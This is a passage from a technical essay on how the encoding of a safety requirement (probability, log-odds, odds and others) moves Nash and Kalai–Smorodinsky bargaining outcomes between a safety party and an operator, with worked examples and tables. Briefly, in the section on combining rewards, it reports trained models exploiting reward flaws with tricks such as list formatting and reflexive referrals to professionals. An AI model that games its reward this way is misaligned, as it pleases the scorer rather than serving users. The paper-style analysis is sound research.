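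The earliest version of the theorem cited in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) is Yakar Kannai's, from 1977. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved it for the Nash solution in 1981. They also showed that any efficient solution with this property must be scale invariant. *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions* (de Koster, Peters and colleagues, 1983) shows that the converse is false by constructing a continuous, efficient and scale-invariant solution under which a concave re-encoding can help. It also proves that the theorem holds for versions of Nash's product that weight the parties unequally. Giving the safety party's gain a larger exponent raises p, but a concave encoding can still only lower it.

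The theorem partly ranks the five encodings. Log-probability is a concave function of each of the others, and the odds are a convex function of each of the others. So on any frontier, the Nash solution for p is lowest under log-probability and highest under the odds, apart from ties. Probability, log-odds and the margin fall in between, in an order that depends on the problem.

### Why log-odds can move the solution either way

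The log-odds are concave in p below one half and convex above it, so the theorem doesn't cover a switch from probability to log-odds when the available policies lie on both sides of one half. In the straight-line example, the switch lowers p from 0.55 to 0.476. If the fallback met the requirement half the time, every policy under discussion would lie in the convex part, and the switch would raise p from 0.75 to 0.782. So if the fallback meets the requirement more than half the time, switching to log-odds won't hurt the safety party under the Nash solution.

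The proof needs only that R(p) falls, which is a weaker condition than concavity. Foncel and Treich show that this is exactly the condition for a new utility function to have more fear of ruin than the old one everywhere. With d = 0.1, the ratio of the log-odds gain to the probability gain falls until p is about 0.73 and then rises. The turning point is above one half because the total gain still includes the steep rise of the log-odds near p = 0.1. If output were 1 − p⁸, so that caution reduced output only slightly until p came close to 1, switching from plain probability to log-odds would raise the Nash solution from 0.772 to 0.784, even though the fallback is the same poor one as before.

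### How far the theorem reaches

Economists usually state the theorem as a claim that risk-averse people do worse in bargaining, because a more concave utility function describes a person who is more reluctant to gamble. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that this connection is fragile. Their test compares the old and new utility functions only at the old agreement. The new function gets its owner a better deal if its marginal utility there is larger relative to its total gain, which is the same as having less fear of ruin at that point. The total gain includes the first step away from disagreement, so a large jump at the bottom of the scale can outweigh the shape of the function everywhere else.

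For example, suppose a safety party's utility rises by 0.9 between p = 0.10 and p = 0.11, and then by only 0.1, at a constant rate, between 0.11 and 1. This party is risk-neutral across almost the whole range, while a party with log-probability utility is risk-averse. On the straight-line frontier, the first party ends up with p = 0.11 and the second with 0.413. The first party gains a lot from reaching an agreement but little from raising p above 0.11. Someone can easily build such a jump into an encoding by accident, for instance by giving "no agreement" a very low score because it feels like a catastrophe.

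Volij and Winter find it odd that attitudes to gambling should affect the Nash solution when two people divide a dollar, since the solution is a definite split with no gamble in it. They rework the problem using Menahem Yaari's "dual" theory of choice, in which people distort probabilities and value money in proportion to its amount. Under this theory, differences in risk aversion among risk-averse bargainers don't affect the split. Risk attitudes matter only among people who like risk, and those who like it more get less, the reverse of the usual result.

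In Yaari's theory, a chance p of winning a fixed prize is worth h(p), where h is increasing, and convex for a risk-averse person. If the prize is that a run meets the requirement, h is an encoding of p. A more risk-averse safety party has a more convex encoding, so on a frontier of single policies it gets at least as high a p as a less risk-averse party would. Under Yaari's theory, then, a party's caution is not a reason to choose a concave encoding such as log-probability.

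### When agreements can be worse than disagreement

The proof also assumes that an agreement gives the party a definite utility above its disagreement utility. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that the direction can reverse when an agreement is a gamble that might leave a party worse off than if talks had failed. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such a gamble, and under the Nash solution it can get them.

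Deploying a new system can be a gamble of this kind. Suppose the fallback meets the requirement half the time, and any new system has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that cuts its probability of meeting the requirement to 0.01. Without the fault that probability is p, and the operator's output is 1 − p in either case. A safety party that averages plain probability over the two cases accepts any p above 0.554, and the Nash solution is p = 0.777. If it averages log-probability instead, it accepts only p above 0.772, and the Nash solution rises to p = 0.882, so the concave encoding makes the system safer here.

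The result depends on when the safety party takes the logarithm. If it first combined the two cases into one overall satisfaction probability, 0.9p + 0.001, and then took the logarithm, the agreement would no longer count as a gamble, so the theorem would apply again and the solution would be 0.760. Saying that the safety party uses log-probability is therefore incomplete whenever p is uncertain.

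Disagreement can be risky too, if nobody knows how well the fallback works. Li, Sun and colleagues studied this kind of problem in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*. For a particular family of utility functions, they derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a party's risk aversion to help or hurt its opponent, and applied them to bargaining over insurance and incentive contracts.

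### Nash on probabilities and sums of log-probabilities

So far only one party has had a safety requirement. Now suppose that several parties each have their own, that policy i-by-i probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and that every requirement is certain to fail if there is no agreement. With plain probability as the utility, the Nash product is p₁p₂…pₙ. Its logarithm is

ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ,

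so one designer who applies Nash's solution to probabilities and another who adds up log-probabilities will always choose the same policy. The logarithm belongs to the solution in the first description and to the encoding in the second.

Programmers use this equivalence because sums are easier to optimise than products. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) finds the outcome with the largest product of payoffs by maximising the sum of their logs, and keeps each payoff slightly above zero so that the logs stay finite.

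The Nash solution with encoding f maximizes the sum of ln[f(p) − f(d)] across the parties. A designer who converts every requirement to log-probability, on the grounds that probabilities combine that way, and then applies the Nash solution has taken a logarithm twice. In the straight-line example, the extra logarithm on the safety party's side moves p from 0.55 to 0.413.

If the requirements are independent and each utility is the plain probability of meeting one requirement, the Nash product p₁p₂…pₙ is also the probability that a run meets all of them. The Nash solution then picks the policy most likely to satisfy everybody at once. This is an attractive justification that doesn't depend on bargaining theory, but it relies on both assumptions.

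The first assumption is that disagreement gives every party zero utility. Suppose policy A meets each of two independent requirements with probability 0.90, while policy B meets them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.80. Policy A is more likely to meet both, with probability 0.81 against 0.792. But if disagreement led to a fallback that met the first requirement 80% of the time and never met the second, the gains over the fallback would be 0.10 and 0.90 under A, and 0.19 and 0.80 under B. The Nash products would be 0.09 for A and 0.152 for B, so the Nash solution would choose B even though it is less likely to meet both requirements.

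The second assumption is that the requirements hold independently. Without it, their separate probabilities don't determine the chance that both hold. If each holds with probability 0.90, that chance can be anywhere from 0.80, when the failures never coincide, to 0.90, when they always do. A policy with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.84 has a smaller product (0.798 rather than 0.81), but it meets both requirements 84% of the time if the first fails only when the second does.

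### Combining helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used the same logic in an experiment in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless, with a separate Bradley–Terry reward for each goal. The usual method was to add the two rewards, perhaps with weights. These rewards are on a log-odds scale, so adding them multiplies the odds.

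They objected that summing log-odds lets a very high score on one property make up for a poor score on the other. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each property, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The product of the odds is 81 for both answers, so their log-odds have the same sum. Assuming independence, the chance of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second.

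They called an answer "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The log-odds that an answer is good are its reward minus the reference answer's reward. The sigmoid function turns these log-odds into a probability, and the logarithm of that probability is the new reward. They then added the new rewards for the two properties.

Wang and colleagues chose log-probability because of the training objective, and their reason applies even with a single property. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength γ, for moving away from the original model. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(u/γ), where u is the reward, and rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. They wanted the multiplier to be the answer's probability of being good, raised to the power 1/γ, which requires u to be the log of that probability. With γ = 1, this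 is equivalent to sampling from the original model and keeping only good answers. An answer with a 0.999 chance of being good then gains about 1% in relative probability over one with a 0.99 chance, whereas with log-odds as the reward it gains a factor of about 10. The derivation determines the encoding only for someone who wants that target distribution and uses that penalty, and it doesn't address how much a good answer is worth to anyone.

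The experiments used a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 model and Anthropic's public datasets of human preferences, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The team used half of each set to train reward models with 220 million parameters, and the other half to train the language model for 20,000 steps. When the team trained for one property at a time, the reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness it was the estimated 85th percentile of the original model's own answers. In the combined test, an answer won if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both properties. The team tried nine weightings of the ordinary rewards and compared the best one with the unweighted sum of log-probabilities.

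The log-probability sum won more often at every distance from the original model. It also won more often without further training, when the team just picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers. Wang and colleagues attributed the gain in models that stayed close to the original mainly to the better way of combining properties, because those models had little opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward. Models trained on the ordinary rewards also used more tricks, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

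The comparison covered log-probability and log-odds but not plain probability. The parties' relative weight also remained a factor. A higher reference for helpfulness makes a "good" answer harder to reach and shifts training towards helpfulness, and the team raised that reference from the median to the 75th percentile for the combined training run.

### Later comparisons

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, did test plain probability, but with only one reward. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, correcting for length. Plain probability reached 70.8%, Wang and colleagues' log-probability reward 47.6%, and the untransformed reward 0.1%. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, and log-probability is bounded only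 from above. Rescaling the reward by its running minimum and maximum reached 67.0%, which supports their argument. But the plain-probability reward compared each answer with individual reference answers, while the log-probability reward used the estimated 85th percentile of the reference answers' scores, so the logarithm alone may not explain the gap between 70.8% and 47.6%.

Other results favour log-probability. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) rewarded a model based on the estimated probability that its answers would pass a kind of Turing test. In a pilot on mathematics and programming questions, using log-probability as the reward raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for log-odds, 9.0 for plain probability and 7.3 for a yes-or-no verdict. The pilot trained each version once and tested it on about 300 questions per subject, so chance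 could account for gaps of a few points.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a general case for log-probability when answers are either right or wrong. It starts from the expansion

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, which is plain probability with a different zero. The proposed method, MaxRL, averages the learning signal over the successful attempts instead of over all attempts. With N attempts per question, this keeps the first N terms, so the number of attempts sets the encoding, from plain probability at N = 1 towards log-probability as N grows. In the reported tests MaxRL did at least as well as GRPO throughout, and in some cases it needed up to 20 times less computation when answering questions.

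Training on many questions resembles bargaining among them. If each question is a party whose utility is its probability of a correct answer, and the disagreement point is zero, then maximising the sum of log-probabilities gives the Nash solution. Suppose a model could answer two questions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or both with probability 0.45. The first option has the higher sum of probabilities (1.0 against 0.9), but the second has the higher sum of log-probabilities because its product is larger (0.20 against 0.09). A few months before MaxRL, Davis and Recht pointed out that the log objective can no longer be naturally read as maximum likelihood when a question has several correct answers. MaxRL treats "the model got it right" as the event whose likelihood it maximises. That makes the statistics consistent, but it doesn't explain why accuracy should be divided among the questions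 according to the Nash solution.

*GTAlign* (2025) explicitly uses a Nash-type product. It scores an assistant's answer by √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's, partly because the score is zero if either side gets nothing. Taking the square root doesn't change which single answer scores highest, but it can change which policy has the highest average score. For example, a policy that produces UL = 1 half the time and UL = 0 otherwise averages 0.5 with or without the root, while one that always produces UL = 0.36 averages 0.36 without the root and 0.6 with it.

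## How the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves when the encoding changes

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, so it depends on the best policy each party could have had as well as on the fallback. With f, g and d as before, and c for the cap on p, the solution is the policy at which

[f(p) − f(d)]/[f(c) − f(d)] = g(p)/g(d).

The operator's greatest possible gain is g(d), because it does best when the safety party gets no more than the fallback would give it.

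The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the encoding f only through f(d), f(p) and f(c), its values at disagreement, at the agreement and at the top of the scale. Changing f between these points does not move the agreement, as long as f keeps increasing. The Nash solution depends on f(d), f(p) and the slope of f at p, but not on f(c).

### A concave encoding lowers p here too

The direction theorem also holds for this solution. To prove it, we rescale the safety party's old and new utilities so that each runs from 0 at d to 1 at c. If the new utility is a concave function of the old, its graph runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and lies on or above the diagonal. Measured by the new utility, the old agreement therefore gives the safety party at least as large a fraction of its possible gain as the operator gets, so p must fall or stay the same to make the fractions equal again. If the function is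 convex, its graph lies on or below the diagonal, so p rises or stays the same.

In the straight-line example with plain probability, each party gets 50% of its greatest gain at p = 0.55. If the safety party switches to log-probability, its fraction at the same policy becomes ln 5.5/ln 10, or 74%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore moves to p = 0.430, where both fractions are 63%.

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) give an example outside safety in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*. Two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first has cost x², the second has cost (1 − x)², and disagreement costs each of them 1. Both solutions give x = 1/2. Squaring the first agent's cost doesn't change how it ranks the numbers, but it moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.618 and the Nash solution to 0.596, both worse for that agent. The squaring changes the agent's gain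 over disagreement from 1 − x² to 1 − x⁴, which is a concave function of the old gain. Gupta and colleagues point out that people can introduce such transformations unintentionally, for instance by fitting a reward model to human comparisons or writing a reward function by hand.

Rausser and Simon show that the theorem is as fragile for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as it is for Nash's. The safety party gets only p = 0.183 when its utility jumps by 0.9 between p = 0.10 and p = 0.11, compared with 0.430 when it uses log-probability as its utility.

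A kink in the middle of the scale can also change the solution if it falls at the agreement. In *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion*, Driesen, Perea and Peters (2009) studied bargainers who lose more utility by falling short of a reference point than they gain by exceeding it by the same amount. They proved that exactly one agreement is the solution when it also serves as the reference point. If the safety party in the straight-line example counts shortfalls double and the operator doesn't, that agreement is p = 0.473 instead of 0.55.

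### The straight-line example with a cap

Using log-probability as the utility hurts the safety party slightly less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than under the Nash solution, which is 0.413. A very poor fallback also hurts that party less. If the fallback met the requirement in 1 run out of 100, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would be 0.28 and the Nash solution 0.24. At 1 run in 1,000, they would be 0.22 and 0.16.

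The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is undefined for the odds, the log-odds and the margin without a cap below 1, because the largest possible gain is infinite and every finite gain is a zero fraction of it. The standard theory excludes this case by assumption. Kıbrıs, and Driesen and colleagues, both define a bargaining problem so that every party's possible gain is limited.

| Encoding | Kalai–Smorodinsky, c = 0.99 | c = 0.999 | c = 0.9999 | Nash, at all three caps |
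|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.547 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability | 0.429 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0.413 |
| Margin | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.683 | 0.494 |
| Log-odds | 0.635 | 0.699 | 0.743 | 0.476 |
| Odds | 0.910 | 0.970 | 0.991 | the cap |

Under plain probability and log-probability, the cap barely affects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Under the other three encodings, the solution approaches 1 as the cap does, but at very different speeds. Under the odds, the agreed failure probability is roughly the square root of the lowest available, so if the best policy fails 100 times less often, the agreed policy fails about 10 times less often. Under the log-odds, the solution rises so slowly that it would reach p = 0.9 only if the best policy failed about 6 times in 10¹⁷ runs.

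The odds encoding is also the only one in the table for which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves the operator much more output than the Nash solution does. With a cap of 0.99, the operator keeps 9% of the maximum output under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 1% under Nash.

The ambiguity in "take the log of the probability" has a large effect here. With a cap of 0.999, reading it as ln p gives 0.430, while reading it as −ln q, a convex function of p, gives 0.801. Nash's solution gives 0.413 and 0.669 respectively. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect in a standard test problem with two quantities to minimise, using 5,000 sampled designs. Taking the logarithm of the first quantity left the set of efficient designs unchanged but moved the solution to one that favoured that quantity. The theorem predicts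 this direction, because the negative logarithm of a cost is a convex function of the original utility. Binois and colleagues list this sensitivity as a drawback of the solution, noting that players could exploit it or shift the solution by accident when comparing objectives of different kinds.

### Why log-odds moves the two solutions in opposite directions

Switching from probability to log-odds lowers p from 0.55 to 0.476 under the Nash solution. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with a cap of 0.999, the same switch raises p from 0.55 to 0.699. The safety party and its reason for using log-odds are the same in both cases.

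On the log-odds scale, the fallback is at −2.2, the policy with p = 0.55 is at 0.2, and the cap is at 6.9. Moving from the fallback to p = 0.55 gives the safety party a gain of 2.4 out of a possible 9.1, or 26%. The operator gets 50% of its maximum gain at that policy, so p has to rise until the two shares are equal.

The Nash solution depends on the gain the safety party has already secured at 0.55, which is 2.4, and on the slope of the log-odds there, which is about 4.0. The long stretch of scale between 0.55 and the cap doesn't affect it. Dividing the gain by the slope gives the party's fear of ruin, 0.59, compared with 0.45 under plain probability. The switch to log-odds therefore makes the party more anxious to avoid a breakdown, and p falls.

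Switching from plain probability to log-odds sometimes moves both solutions in the same direction. The steep part of the log-odds scale near p = 0.1 makes the safety party's fraction look large, and the steep part near the cap makes it look small. In this example, the second effect is stronger only if the cap is above about 0.89. With a cap of 0.8, the switch lowers the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome from 0.494 to 0.474, so both solutions move in the operator's favour.

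The table's constant Nash figures follow from independence of irrelevant alternatives. Raising the cap adds policies at the safe end and leaves the Nash product at every existing policy unchanged. Under log-odds, none of the added policies has a larger product than the one at 0.476, so the solution stays there. Under the odds, the product keeps rising up to the cap, so the solution moves to the new safest policy.

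Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution satisfies a weaker version of the same condition, which Imai (1983) called "independence of irrelevant alternatives other than ideal point" in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*. Removing an unchosen policy can change the outcome only if that policy was somebody's best. *Rational Bargaining* (2026), which builds its own solution on a condition of this kind, describes the ideal point as an anchor for relating different parties' utilities. If removing an option lowers the anchor, the utilities must be rescaled, which changes how the group sees the remaining options.

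### A policy nobody intends to run

Suppose a developer has six policies, with satisfaction probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.99, and outputs on the same straight line. The operator most prefers the first, which has an output of 0.90. With so few policies, there may be none that equalises the fractions exactly. In that case, Binois and colleagues choose the efficient policy whose smaller fraction is largest, a rule they take from Jens Leth Hougaard and Mich Tvede.

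If the safety party uses log-odds, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks 0.65. Suppose an engineer adds a seventh policy that meets the requirement in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and produces one ten-thousandth of the maximum output. Nobody expects to run this policy, and the solution doesn't pick it, but adding it moves the choice from 0.65 to 0.75 and reduces the operator's output from 0.35 to 0.25. With plain probability, the solution picks 0.55 before and after the addition. Nash's solution picks 0.45 under log-odds and 0.55 under plain probability, with or without the seventh policy.

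Policies like the seventh one are easy to find. A robot that barely moves will stay out of a marked zone almost every time. The ideal point includes only policies that leave the other party at least as well off as disagreement, so whether such a policy counts depends on what the operator gets if talks fail. In the straight-line example the fallback produces nothing, so even a policy with almost no output qualifies. If the fallback produced 5% of the maximum output, the operator would reject anything safer than p = 0.95, and 0.95 would act as the cap. Log-odds would then have a finite ideal point without anyone choosing one, and the solution would be 0.552, compared with 0.525 for plain probability.

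That protection depends on how one defines the ideal point. Kıbrıs mentions a variant by Kalai and Robert Rosenthal that uses each party's best outcome among all feasible agreements, including those the other party would reject. Under that definition, the barely moving robot would again count toward the ideal point.

Even when everyone agrees which policy is the safest, its satisfaction probability p may be hard to estimate precisely. Suppose it has completed 1,000 runs without a violation. A policy with p = 0.997 would do this about 5% of the time, and one with p = 0.9999 about 90% of the time. Under log-odds, the agreement is 0.672 if p = 0.997 and 0.743 if p = 0.9999. To settle which value of p to use, the parties would have to further test a policy they don't want.

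Replacing 1 with a number just below it avoids this measurement problem but makes the agreement depend on that number. Under log-odds, a limit of 0.999 gives p = 0.699 and a limit of 0.999999 gives 0.799. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates bargaining theory into reinforcement learning terms, observes that a designer must specify each agent's fallback and usually leaves it implicit. With an unbounded encoding, the upper limit is another such choice.

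### Should the best attainable outcome count?

Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can reply that it is supposed to respond to policies nobody chooses. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives the usual fairness argument, that a party with better options should come out of the bargaining better off. On this view, a safety party that could have had 0.9999 gives up more by settling for 0.65 than one that could only have had 0.99, and the agreement should reflect that.

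*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to machine learning, treating groups of people who must share one predictive model as bargainers. Each group's fraction is the reduction in its prediction error from a simple baseline, divided by the largest reduction any model in the class could achieve for it. In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. Age can improve predictions for non-white workers about ten times as much as for white workers. A common method, which minimises the largest gap between a group's error and the lowest error achievable for that group, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but left predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, at −74%. Equalising the fractions gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

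Measuring gains against what is attainable seems sensible there, and it is possible because squared error can't fall below zero, so each group's best result is finite. Han and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the set of achievable errors is closed and bounded, as bargaining theory requires. They suggest using the same criterion to balance different performance measures, and a safety score could be one of them. But if that score were the log-odds of meeting a requirement, and a system could meet it with certainty, the best score would be infinite and gains couldn't be measured as a fraction of it.

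Monotonicity requires only that the safety party not lose when safer policies become available and the operator's best outcome stays the same. It doesn't determine how much the party should gain. Raising the cap from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the safety party's greatest possible gain by 0.4% under log-probability, 1.1% under plain probability, 39% under the margin and 68% under log-odds. Under the odds, it becomes about 100 times as large. All of these encodings satisfy monotonicity, so the size of the shift comes from the encoding, and the fairness argument can't justify it.

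The operator also has reason to complain. On the full straight line, that change of cap lowers its output under log-odds from 0.365 to 0.257, although no policy has been withdrawn and the fallback is the same. This can happen because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as Kıbrıs explains, is sensitive to changes in the ideal point and so violates the stronger condition that nobody should lose when the set of agreements grows.

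If the safety party values every tenfold cut in failures equally, it gives up a lot by not getting a policy with p = 0.9999, and the operator's loss is what Kalai and Smorodinsky's idea of fairness requires. But if the party's engineers used log-odds only because their software reports them, a reporting convention has reduced the operator's output by almost 30%.

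## A worked example with small failure probabilities

In the straight-line example, the system violates the requirement in roughly half its runs. Safety-critical systems fail far less often, and their engineers tend to count improvements in factors of ten. Suppose a developer can cut a system's failure probability q from 1 in 100 to as little as 1 in 100,000, and each tenfold cut costs a third of the maximum output. If t is the number of tenfold cuts, which can be any number from 0 to 3 and need not be whole, then

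q = 10^(−2−t) and output = 1 − t/3.

If the parties do not agree, they keep a fallback that produces nothing and fails in 1 run out of 100. They must settle on a single policy. Letting them choose between policies at random would change some of the results.

The range is realistic for industrial safety equipment. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* summarises the international standard IEC 61508, which sorts rarely used safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, into four "safety integrity levels" by their probability of failing when needed. Each level covers a factor of ten, and levels 2 to 4 run from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000.

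The two parties are realistic too. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, managers judge product developers largely on speed but reliability engineers on reliability, so the two groups disagree about how much testing to do and how often to release new code. Teams usually reach some informal balance, but that balance may be just "a function of the negotiating skills of the engineers involved".

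### Why each tenfold cut might cost the same

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla for five years, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that progress in that field is a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and Karpathy said each further nine takes the same amount of work. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and he wasn't sure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three in those years.

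*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact case. Its system, MAKER, splits a long task into single steps and asks a language model for each step repeatedly, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If errors are independent and the right answer has only one rival, voting raises the odds of a correct step to the power k. The log-odds are therefore proportional to k, and the average number of answers needed is very nearly proportional to k as well. If a single answer is right 90% of the time, a lead of two votes takes 2.4 answers on average and leaves a failure probability of 1 in 82. A lead of five takes 6.2 answers and leaves 1 in 59,050. Each extra vote of lead cuts failures about ninefold and takes about 1.3 more answers. If the operator counts its output net of the computing bill, the frontier looks much like the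 one above.

MAKER, with a required lead of three votes, solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves, without an error. But one step needed 18 rounds of voting, because the model's mistakes on it were not independent. More votes can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, so the number of votes needed to cut the failure rate by another factor of ten could rise steeply where errors are shared.

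### Plain probability worked through

With plain probability, the safety party's gain over disagreement is

0.01 − q = 0.01 × (1 − 10^(−t)).

The operator's gain is its output, 1 − t/3. The factor of 0.01 is only a unit, so the Nash solution maximises

(1 − 10^(−t)) × (1 − t/3).

This product is 0.570 at t = 0.5, 0.600 at t = 1 and 0.484 at t = 1.5. Equating the two parties' fears of ruin gives

10^t = 1 + (3 − t) ln 10,

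which holds at t = 0.785, where the product is 0.617. The agreed failure probability is 10^(−2.785), or 1.6 × 10⁻³, and the operator keeps 74% of the maximum output.

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the safety party's greatest possible gain is 0.00999, at t = 3, and the operator's is 1, at t = 0. Equal fractions require

(1 − 10^(−t))/0.999 = 1 − t/3,

which gives t = 0.658. Each party gets 78% of its greatest gain, and the failure probability is 2.2 × 10⁻³.

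Both solutions stop before the first tenfold cut is complete. That cut prevents 9 failures in every 1,000 runs, the next prevents 0.9 and the last 0.09, so on a plain-probability scale the first cut provides 90% of the safety party's possible gain. The operator pays the same amount for each cut. Google values reliability this way when each request earns the same revenue. For a service that earns $1 million, raising the success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, and by the same calculation raising it to 99.999% would be worth another $90.

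### Results for all five encodings

| Encoding | Nash: failure probability | Nash: output | Kalai–Smorodinsky: failure probability | Kalai–Smorodinsky: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.74 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.78 |
| Log-probability | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.74 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.78 |
| Margin | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.54 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.53 |
| Log-odds | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.50 |
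| Odds | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.22 |

In a million runs, the Nash solution allows about 1,640 failures if the safety party uses plain probability and 27 if it uses the odds.

Because every available policy now has p close to 1, switching from probability to log-probability raises the agreed failure probability by less than half of one per cent under either solution. The switch mattered more in the straight-line example. An engineer who uses −ln q as the utility instead gets t = 1.5 and a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, about a fifth of the Nash figure for ln p.

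At these probabilities, the log-odds give almost the same answer as −ln q, because both rise by about the same amount with each tenfold cut in q. Each cut also lowers the operator's utility by the same amount, so the frontier is almost a straight line. As in the straight-line example with plain probability, both solutions are at the midpoint, which is one and a half of the three available cuts.

Many people who work on safety also talk about reliability this way. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares safety thresholds from several industries in base-10 log-odds, which roughly equal the number of nines (0.9999 is about 4). According to the AI Safety Book's *Nines of Reliability*, an improvement from 98% to 99% is about 25 times "more meaningful" than one from 62% to 63%. If the utility is plain probability, the two improvements are worth the same.

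The textbook also points out that where a failure would mean ruin, an extra nine makes the expected lifespan ten times longer, which could support a different encoding. If runs are independent, the expected number of runs up to and including the first failure is 1/q, which is the odds plus 1. A safety party that values each extra run of expected lifespan equally therefore has the odds as its utility. If it instead values each doubling of lifespan equally, its utility is −ln q, which is very nearly the log-odds. Under the Nash solution, the first party gets an expected lifespan of about 37,000 runs and the second about 3,200.

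Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the odds row reverses the pattern in the probability row. With the odds, the last tenfold cut accounts for 90% of the safety party's possible gain, and the operator keeps 22% of the maximum output, compared with 78% when the probability is used.

Using the margin as the utility gives an outcome close to the log-odds one but slightly less safe. The three cuts in failure probability add 0.76, 0.63 and 0.55 standard deviations to the margin, so the earlier cuts are worth somewhat more. Cook's approximation, in which the margin grows roughly as the square root of the number of nines, fits this pattern well.

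### Encoding against solution

Changing the encoding changes the failure probability by a factor of up to 61 under the Nash solution and 49 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, while changing the solution with the encoding fixed changes it by a factor of at most 1.7, in the odds row. Under either solution, the probability and log-probability encodings lead to IEC 61508 level 2, the margin and log-odds encodings to level 3, and the odds encoding to level 4.

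Comparing failure probabilities by their ratio already measures change in factors of ten, so someone who thinks in plain probability could object that the satisfaction probability changes only from 0.9984 to 0.99997. The operator's output avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, since switching encodings changes it by up to 0.59 and switching bargaining solutions changes it by less than 0.08.

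The comparison also covers five encodings but only two solutions, and the odds encoding is an extreme choice. Without it, the encoding still changes the failure probability by a factor of 5 under Nash and 7 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, while the solution changes it by a factor of at most 1.3. On this frontier, then, a team that debates Nash against Kalai–Smorodinsky but takes the encoding from its software is focusing on the less important choice.

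### A different fallback

The next table gives the agreed failure probabilities for two other fallbacks, one that fails in 1 run in 10 and one that fails in 1 run in 1,000. Both still produce nothing, and the available policies are the same as before.

| Encoding | Nash, fallback 1 in 10 | Kalai–Smorodinsky, fallback 1 in 10 | Nash, fallback 1 in 1,000 | Kalai–Smorodinsky, fallback 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
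| Probability | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Log-probability | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 6.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Margin | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Log-odds | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Odds | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

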